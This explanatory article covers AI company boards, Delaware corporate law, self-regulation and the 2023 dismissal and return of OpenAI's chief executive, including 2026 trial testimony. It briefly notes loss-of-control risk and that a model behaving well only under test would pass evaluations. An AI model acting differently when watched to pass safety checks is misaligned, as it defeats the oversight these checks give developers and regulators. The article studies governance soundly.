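# AI company boards, self-regulation, and whether present governance failures should come before regulation of long-term risk

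## What does the board of an AI company do, and what is the dispute about?

A board of directors is the group of people with legal authority over a company, including the power to appoint and dismiss its chief executive. Two of the leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), chose unusual arrangements for their boards. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) explain in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that both companies worried that developers who consider only profit will make unsafe choices when those choices are more profitable. Each company therefore gave people with no duty to maximise profit a say in who runs the business.

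In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within a week. Critics cite this and later episodes as signs that the boards of AI companies cannot do their jobs. The dispute is about whether governments should delay regulating the risks of much more capable future AI until oversight of today's companies has improved.

### Directors and managers

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's company law is the natural place to look for what a board does. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the business of a company "shall be managed by or under the direction of" its board. The words "under the direction of" matter most in practice, because they allow directors to let managers run the company and to supervise them.

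According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to the law, the decisions that stay with the board include the long-term business plan and the hiring and firing of executives. Certain major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives a longer list in its principles of corporate governance. Boards review budgets and large investments, align executives' pay with the company's longer-term interests, watch for conflicts of interest and are responsible for the integrity of the accounts. They also specify the types and degree of risk the company will accept.

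At an AI company, the directors might decide whether to commit billions of dollars to data centres and how much risk of misuse is tolerable, while the chief executive and staff train the models, test them and prepare them for release. It is less clear whether a particular release goes to the board. Delaware's statute doesn't list products that need a board vote, so directors who want to make the final decision on a release must reserve it for themselves or give it to a committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, oversees safety on behalf of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and can halt a model's release.

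Directors act as a group, normally by majority vote at a meeting. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect them and can usually remove them, so authority runs from shareholders to directors to the chief executive. Many directors work part-time and depend on managers for information about the company. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, though it expects them to read those reports critically.

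### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors hold power on behalf of other people, and the law gives them a fiduciary duty to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. This duty has two main parts. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company, which rules out using their seats for personal gain or breaking the law to make a profit. It also requires a good-faith effort to see that the company has compliance policies and that senior managers follow them.

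Courts give directors considerable leeway when enforcing these duties. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it later proves unwise. A breach of the duty of care usually requires gross negligence. A board can therefore preside over a disaster without breaching any duty, and a critic who says that an AI company's board "failed" is not necessarily claiming that it broke the law.

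Directors of a nonprofit must also act in the interest of the organisation's mission, an obligation that an article from Digital Planet, a site at Tufts University, calls the duty of obedience. OpenAI's board in 2023 was a nonprofit board, so its members could at least argue that their duty to the mission came before the interests of investors.

### Ethics boards

Several technology companies have also set up an "ethics board", which is easily confused with the board of directors. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, use the term for a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Most ethics boards only advise. Microsoft's AETHER Committee, for example, advises the company's leaders on the challenges and opportunities of AI. An ethics board usually cannot force the directors to do anything, and if it is inside the company, senior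 managers can disband it.

Two cases show how little an advisory board can do when a company acts without its support. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. If Axon's board of directors had objected, it could have cancelled the project or replaced the executives behind it. Google closed its external AI advisory council a week after announcing it, amid protests over two of its appointees, whereas managers cannot dissolve a board of directors in this way.

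Meta's Oversight Board, the one exception that Schuett and colleagues found, can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Its authority comes from a contract and covers only those decisions. If a company defies such a body, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. Below, "board" means a board of directors.

### Companies with a public purpose

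Directors of an ordinary Delaware company ultimately work for the shareholders' financial return, although the business judgment rule leaves them some room to weigh social risks. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance that return against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, the company writes its purpose into its founding certificate. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance (in a listed company, a stake worth $2 million is enough if that is less). Members of the public cannot sue under these provisions, even if the company's stated purpose is to benefit them.

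A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation directors on 29 July 2026, in a case about a financing deal that could raise investors' stake in a private company from about a quarter of its shares to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value for shareholders, but the judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance all three interests instead. The judge still dismissed the claims. The statute treats a balancing decision as adequate if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The ruling confirms that directors may put a public purpose ahead of the highest price, but it does much less to make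 an unwilling board do so.

Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit organisation appoints the board of a for-profit company, so investors can put money in without gaining the power to choose directors. The arrangement also exists outside AI. For example, a nonprofit institute owns the Philadelphia Inquirer, a for-profit newspaper. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation through which OpenAI raises capital, and can replace them at any time. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove a majority of the company's directors.

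### Self-regulation, external regulation and regulatory capacity

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry sets and enforces limits on itself without being legally required to. AI developers do this mainly through safety frameworks, which are published company policies on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and decisions. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

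Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The frameworks differ a good deal. Eight of the twelve include conditions for halting a model's development, and nine include conditions for halting its deployment. All twelve provide for their own revision, so a company can change a limit it finds inconvenient unless a law prevents it.

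External regulation means rules that a government, or a body empowered by law, sets and enforces. A document can move from self-regulation to external regulation when the law starts to require it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, though the developer still decides much of what it contains. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation, lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 beside the Californian law and argues that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments".

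Regulatory capacity is the staff, expertise, information, legal powers and money that a government needs to make and enforce good rules. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, establish secure ways of testing models and design flexible legal authority. Having this capacity is different from using it, and they want governments to build a great deal of it while avoiding overregulation in the short term. A company's board does not have this kind of capacity. It oversees one company, its powers come from company law, and it gets its information largely from the company's own managers. A regulator can have powers over a whole industry, and the law can entitle it to demand information that no company would volunteer.

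### Near-term and long-term concerns

Near-term concerns are harms and governance failures that exist now or are imminent. One example is algorithmic bias, as when software that screens job applicants systematically marks down members of one group. Another is a self-driving car that injures a pedestrian. Long-term concerns are risks from more capable future AI. The best-known is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Another is that a state with far more capable AI than its rivals could use it to gain a decisive military advantage.

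These labels describe kinds of risk and do not fix a date. Winter and Bullock, for instance, start from a real possibility that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years, so some "long-term" concerns could arise within that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, covers evidence published before December 2025. It concludes that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, add that people use the two labels to mark several differences at once, including how advanced the technology is, how soon its effects arrive, and how certain or extreme they are.

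The phrase "near-term governance failure" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a company fails to oversee itself now, as when directors do not hear of a safety problem, or hear of it and cannot get managers to act. It can also mean that a society fails to deal with harms AI causes now. If the recruitment software above turns away qualified people for years because no authority checks it, or because the law gives them no remedy, then legislators, regulators or courts have failed, however diligent the software company's directors may be. The OECD incident data compiled in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which run to August 2026, record harms to people's rights, physical safety and economic assets.

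A company's failure to oversee itself is a separate problem from the harm it does to the public. A company with an attentive board may still sell a lawful product that hurts people outside it, and a weak board may not lead to any harm for a time. Better directors, or directors with better information and stronger powers, would help with the failure of oversight. Unchecked harm to the public calls for legislation, enforcement and access to the courts. Someone who proposes to "fix present governance first" could mean either problem, and these are quite different proposals.

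### The dispute

By the end of November 2023, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) had already used the events at OpenAI to argue, in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, that a society wanting to slow the rollout of AI would need "top-down government regulation". On their reading, a board's failure is a reason for governments to step in, whereas people who argue for delay take the same failure as a reason for governments to hold back, at least on long-term risk.

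Another argument for delay rests on a lack of observed harm. A technology executive quoted in Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* wanted no regulation "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening". This argument would stand even if every board worked perfectly. Both arguments involve what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

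The premature-regulation argument is that the boards of AI companies cannot manage even the oversight their companies need today, so regulation of long-term risk should wait until present oversight works.

The opposing view is that recognising both near-term and long-term concerns is "mostly complementary", as an essay in Lawfare puts it. Supporters of this view argue that each concern strengthens the case for overseeing AI from design to deployment. They say governments should start now, because regulatory capacity takes years to build, and proceed in steps that address both.

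## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Wednesday he was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. People who cite these events rely on different accounts of why the board acted. The evidence improved in spring 2026, when several of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor.

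### The six directors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money that large models require. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* explains that the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation and that the subsidiary capped investors' returns. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft still invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

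By November 2023 the board had only six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The other three were independent and held no shares in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

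Four votes were therefore enough to remove the chief executive. Several directors had left in quick succession, which made his removal possible. Sutskever said under oath in October 2025 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### 17 to 22 November 2023

The board announced the dismissal in a short statement on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2023). The board said that a "deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had hindered its ability to do its job and that it no longer had confidence in him. The statement gave no example of what Altman had concealed or misstated. Altman later testified that he told the directors this was "a terrible way to execute it" and that they replied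 it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026).

The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as president, but he quit the same afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*.

Over the weekend the board looked for a way to continue without Altman. The remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever confirmed the discussions at the trial and said he was "not excited" about the merger (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). The talks ended quickly. A former head of the software site GitHub reportedly declined the interim post (Search Engine Journal, 2023). Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch,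 then took over from Murati.

On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America later recounted. The same day OpenAI's employees released a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned. More than 500 had signed by the time Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* appeared that day, and over 700 of about 770 employees eventually did. One of them was Sutskever, who wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

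On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, these included removing the original board and vetting a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

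### Speed, safety or trust

The board's statement was so brief that commentators had to guess at the reasons. Many assumed that the directors thought OpenAI was moving too fast. Understanding AI cited reports that they had become uncomfortable with Altman's timetable for commercialising GPT-4, then the company's leading model, and assumed that the four directors believed they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI. Some circumstantial evidence supported this reading. OpenAI had moved computing resources from research to ChatGPT after the chatbot's success, and Sutskever had reportedly grown more worried about the dangers of AGI. However, the directors had not said that speed was the reason, so commentators were inferring it from the directors' known concerns.

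An outside review reached a different conclusion. In December 2023 a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. The summary OpenAI released in March 2024 attributes the dismissal to "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman. According to the summary, the directors were not acting on worries about unsafe products, weak security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and commercial partners.

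WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also concluded that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It was more critical of the process, finding that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

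Outsiders cannot check these findings against the evidence because OpenAI published only the summary (OODA Loop, 2024). The committee that commissioned the review also belonged to a board that took office as part of Altman's return. However, Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, a conclusion that did not help the new board justify reversing the dismissal.

The finding about safety concerns only the directors' reasons for acting. A director can stop trusting a chief executive because of what he said about a safety procedure, without believing that any particular product is dangerous. Testimony at the trial described such a case.

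### What the directors had not been told

Musk's lawyers presented testimony from several of the people behind the dismissal, some of it recorded. Toner said there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behaviour relating to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had already given part of this account in a 2024 podcast, though not under oath.

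Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The directors learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Toner saw screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026).

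Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, recalled a stronger reaction. She said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

Managers do not necessarily break a rule by launching a product without telling the board, but directors cannot decide whether they want a say in a launch they do not know about. McCauley made a similar point about OpenAI's structure as a whole, testifying that it was supposed to resist pressure from investors but depended on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra.

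The most specific allegation concerns OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed new models before release and is separate from the board of directors. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) and *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) both report that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

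McCauley told the court about the same incident and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported that the release of GPT-4 in India was another warning sign for the directors.

Musk's side paid David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, as an expert on nonprofit governance. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission and the directors needed complete and reliable information about it. His opinion depends on the assumed facts, which it was not his role to establish.

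### How good was the board's evidence?

According to Murati, Altman made the false statement to her, not to the directors. They learned of it largely through Sutskever, who had written a 52-page memo at the request of the three independent directors. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to those three. He later explained that if Altman had learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

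The memo was weaker evidence than its length suggests. When lawyers questioned Sutskever before the trial, he said most or all of its screenshots had come from Murati. He had not asked the company's lawyers for their version of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. He recalled no discussion with the other directors about interviewing the people the memo named as possible witnesses. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

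In November 2023 the directors were relying on second-hand evidence for at least some of the most serious claims, which fits WilmerHale's finding that the board acted without a full inquiry. Murati gave a first-hand account of the statement about the safety review when she testified in 2026. Her testimony strengthens the case that the directors' distrust had a real basis, but it cannot show that they had checked the claim when they voted.

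Most of these witnesses had some reason to be unsympathetic to Altman. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats when he returned, and Murati and Sutskever had since founded their own AI companies. But Sutskever also had a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, so he stood to lose a great deal if his evidence damaged the company. Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive despite everything she described.

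### Altman's and OpenAI's side

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about "the misunderstandings". Molo listed four witnesses, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, who had said under oath that Altman lied to or misled them. Altman answered that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice.

Altman was less categorical about his honesty in general. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). When Molo asked whether business associates had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say so. He told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

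OpenAI's lawyers focused on Musk. They argued that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm, and that he objected only after failing to gain control of it. They said his $38 million in donations had come without conditions, and that the suit was an attempt to damage a competitor to xAI, the company he launched in 2023. OpenAI had already addressed the dismissal in March 2024, when its new board considered WilmerHale's findings and declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

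### The verdict of May 2026

The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

Musk's two main claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman were that they had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he gave his money (breach of charitable trust) and had wrongly profited from doing so (unjust enrichment). He wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, the for-profit company unwound, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts.

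Musk had three years to sue, according to Fortune (2026). He filed in 2024, and the jury found that he was too late. In effect, the jurors believed he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before filing.

The verdict therefore left the lawsuit's main questions open. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust or whether its founders had unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that the jury also did not rule on the claim that Microsoft had assisted a breach, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk's attempts to hire away its staff should count against him. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the jury had "reached the right result". Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

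Even a verdict on those questions might not have settled the argument about November 2023, because neither claim depended on whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. Musk's lawyers spent a good deal of time on the episode, largely to challenge Altman's credibility, but the verdict was not a finding on whether he had been candid with his board. On that point, the trial added only testimony, which Altman disputes.

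### Why the dismissal did not hold

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, as WilmerHale accepted, and OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out. The pressure on the board came from employees who could leave and a business partner willing to hire them.

The employees' threat was effective because their departure would have left the board with little to govern. If most of the staff had gone to Microsoft, the nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI, but it would have had no authority over the people who knew how to build its models. OpenAI also needed continued funding to train larger models, which gave Microsoft leverage regardless of the founding documents' terms. As Understanding AI argued at the time, driving out the staff could shift power to companies that cared less about safety.

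Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, testified that she signed the letter because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to be less committed to safety. Sutskever said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati, who told the court that Altman had been deceptive, also said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of whether Altman had been honest with the board. Many of the other signatories may have trusted him completely, but people who doubted him also had reasons to want him back.

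The directors had also prepared badly for the reaction. According to WilmerHale, they did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company, and Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Murati, whom they had chosen to lead OpenAI, had to press them for a fuller justification. The directors had worked in secret because they thought the chief executive could block their investigation. As a result, they entered the crisis without having fully tested their evidence or explained their case to the staff. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

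Better preparation might have changed the outcome. The directors could have published examples of what Altman had misrepresented, or found a successor whom the employees would accept. Neither step would have removed Microsoft's offer or OpenAI's need for capital, so it is hard to know whether a more experienced board would have prevailed.

The board's one other option was to let the company collapse. During the crisis, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that it would be consistent. This is at least a coherent position for a nonprofit director, whose duty is to the mission and not to the survival of a business. Sutskever disagreed with her about their situation. On 21 November the board reinstated Altman as chief executive.

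## Why do boards find it hard to oversee AI companies?

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but they relied on other people for evidence, and on employees and investors to keep the company running afterwards. Boards in other industries face similar difficulties, but some features of AI development make them worse, and company law does little to correct them.

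### Information and expertise

Directors depend on managers for information, and Schuett (2023) describes the result as a principal-agent problem in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives do the risky work, know more about it and may report only what they think the directors want to hear.

A board can miss a safety concern even if nobody lies. Suppose a safety team gets a worrying result when it tests a new model. The head of research summarises the result for the chief executive, who mentions it in one line of a long report to the board. Each summary may be fair, but the directors may still not realise that some staff wanted to delay the release.

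Managers increasingly use AI to produce the reports that directors read. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), public companies rely on AI systems to monitor compliance and cybersecurity and to detect anomalies. A director who reads the results is trusting a system that even the managers may not fully understand.

Better access to raw evidence would help only directors who can judge it. Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities may mislead:

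- The developer may not test for a particular capability at all.
- Results from a laboratory may not predict how a model behaves in real use.
- The people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, and they have strong incentives to release it quickly.
- Most tests record what a model does without showing why, so a model that behaved well only under test would pass.

A director with a background in finance or law is unlikely to spot any of these problems in a summary of results. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) point out in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that AI systems often operate as "black boxes", which makes it harder both to monitor them and to work out what went wrong after an incident.

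Directors may also focus too much on public releases. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced models will first be used inside the companies that develop them, for example for AI research, and that some may never be released to the public. A board that votes only on public releases would have no vote on a model that the company keeps for itself.

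### Staff who can leave together

Much of an AI company's value lies in the people who know how to build models, and competitors want to hire them. OpenAI's employees wrote in their letter to the board that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees" (quoted in Fan and Nguyen 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). People who threaten to resign over a colleague's dismissal normally risk their income, and each has to worry about being the only one to go. A job offer to everyone removes most of that risk.

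Employees who hold shares have a further reason to resist the dismissal of a chief executive whom investors trust. If the dismissal frightens investors, the shares lose value, so employees can gain financially from the chief executive's return, even if they doubt that person's candour.

A staff revolt can defeat a board in an ordinary business too. In June 2014 the directors of Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, fired the chief executive, Arthur Demoulas, for refusing to give them information or meet with them. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026), Judge Laster recounts that Demoulas responded by leading a weeks-long walkout and customer boycott. All the stores eventually closed, and the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt. The dispute ended when Demoulas and his three sisters bought out the rest of the family for $1.6 billion,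 and he returned as chief executive.

In 2025 a different Market Basket board dismissed Demoulas again, and this time the dismissal held. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) attributes the directors' success in court largely to their patience and records. Three independent directors had joined the board over five years and tried to work with Demoulas. In August 2024 they gave him a written list of concerns, including budgets and succession. When they heard that his lieutenants were preparing another walkout, they suspended him and key members of his team, commissioned an outside investigation and tried mediation before dismissing him. Laster upheld their decisions in April 2026.

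Market Basket's directors also worked partly in secret, forming a committee that excluded the one director who might have warned Demoulas, and the court accepted this. Secrecy alone therefore does not explain why OpenAI's board failed. Market Basket's directors had more time, a better record, and the support of the sisters, who together controlled a majority of the votes. Their company was also less vulnerable to departures, because a supermarket chain keeps its stores and supplier contracts if some managers leave. An AI company that loses its researchers keeps its existing models but may be unable to build the next one.

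### A worked example

The following example is invented. A nonprofit board believes that its chief executive is misleading it, and the directors score each possible outcome by its value to the nonprofit's mission:

| Outcome | Value to the mission |
|---|---|
| The board dismisses the chief executive and the staff stay | 100 |
| The board dismisses the chief executive and the staff leave for a firm with no such oversight | −50 |
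| The board does nothing | 20 |

If *p* is the probability that the staff stay, the expected value of dismissal is 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), or 150*p* − 50. Dismissal is better than doing nothing only if this value is greater than 20, so *p* must exceed 70/150, or about 47%.

Suppose the directors first estimate a 70% chance that staff will stay. Dismissing the chief executive is then worth 55, compared with 20 for doing nothing. A rival now announces that it will hire anyone who resigns, and the directors lower their estimate to 30%. Dismissal is now worth −5, so they leave the chief executive in place, even though their evidence of misconduct is as strong as before. The offer has deterred the board before the rival has hired anyone, and a chief executive who knows about it has less reason to fear the directors.

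The threshold also depends on the other numbers. If departing staff would scatter among many careful employers, so that their leaving was worth 0 instead of −50, the board would need only a 20% chance that they would stay. The threshold also falls to 20% if the misconduct is so serious that doing nothing is worth −20. A board in this position can still act against the most serious misconduct, but it has to tolerate a lot of less serious misconduct.

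The example leaves out what directors can do to improve their chances. They can find a successor whom the staff respect, explain their evidence or, like Market Basket's directors, suspend the chief executive while lawyers investigate. The example also treats inaction as a single decision, although a chief executive who misleads the board once without consequences may do so again.

### Investors, suppliers and rivals

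In an ordinary startup, investors have direct power over the board. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms usually take board seats when they invest and together often hold most of the votes, which lets them influence the hiring and firing of senior managers. If the company grows more slowly than planned and needs rescuing, new investors may insist on a new board.

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to limit investors' control, but investors can still refuse to fund them. If a board delays a profitable model, the company's next round of funding may cost more or come with conditions. McDonnell and Rozenshtein noted in 2024 that even the $6.5 billion OpenAI was then raising might not cover its future computing costs. Microsoft obtained a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board after Altman's return but later gave it up.

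A computing supplier has similar power over an AI developer, especially if it is also an investor. Moving the training of a large model to another company's data centres takes time, and other suppliers may have no spare capacity. The supplier can therefore affect the developer's plans through prices and delivery dates, even without a vote on the developer's decisions.

Competition makes oversight hard even for directors who are free from these pressures. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as a "giant negative externality", meaning that much of the harm from one company's recklessness would fall on people outside it. If a cautious company slows down alone, its rivals can still cause the harm it was trying to avoid. The cautious company may also lose researchers, because even engineers who worry about AI risk want to work on the most advanced systems.

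A director who cares about safety may oppose a delay, believing it would help a less careful competitor. This will sometimes be correct, but executives can use the same argument against any delay. Directors can rarely test it because they do not know how far ahead their rivals are or what those rivals would do.

### Directors who sit on two boards

When a nonprofit controls a company, the same person may sit on both boards. Suppose a safety test justifies a three-month delay that would cost shareholders a billion dollars. As a director of the nonprofit, this person should ask what serves the mission, but if the company is a public benefit corporation, they must also weigh the shareholders' loss as one of its directors.

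The law eases this conflict by letting directors of a public benefit corporation put the public purpose first. It does less to resolve the conflict over supervision. The nonprofit's board is supposed to judge the company's board and replace its members if necessary, so directors who sit on both must judge their own decisions. Fan and Nguyen attribute the friction on OpenAI's board to the pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit business.

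Complete separation would also have a drawback. A wholly separate nonprofit board would depend even more on what the company chose to report, because it would have no directors on the company's board to hear about its plans directly.

### What the law requires of directors

Company law lets directors supervise firmly but seldom forces them to. The business judgment rule, under which courts defer to careful decisions by directors without a conflict of interest, protected Market Basket's directors when they dismissed Demoulas, a commercially successful chief executive. He had to prove that they had acted in bad faith or without due care, and he could not. The court also left it to directors to judge how much information to gather before acting.

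The same deference protects directors who study a safety risk and decide to accept it, even if they turn out to be badly wrong.

A public benefit duty does little to compel a company to act in the public interest. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that it relies on statements of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, none of which would do much to stop a company that used the public interest as a pretext. Only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce the duty, and they often have a financial interest in faster growth.

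Delaware's oversight duty, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case, comes closest to a legal requirement that boards supervise their companies. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026), Judge Zurn described the two main ways directors breach it: they completely fail to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, shareholders who sue must show more than gross negligence. They must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties.

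#### Ice cream and aircraft

The leading modern case, Marchand v. Barnhill, concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Atkins and Lockwood (2019) report in *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* that its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The shareholders alleged that Blue Bell's directors had no food safety committee and, as Goodwin (2019) explains, no specific system for ensuring that the company's only product was safe to eat. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed in 2019. According to Cooley PubCo (2019), the court asked whether the directors had made a good-faith effort to have any monitoring at all, not whether the monitoring was effective.

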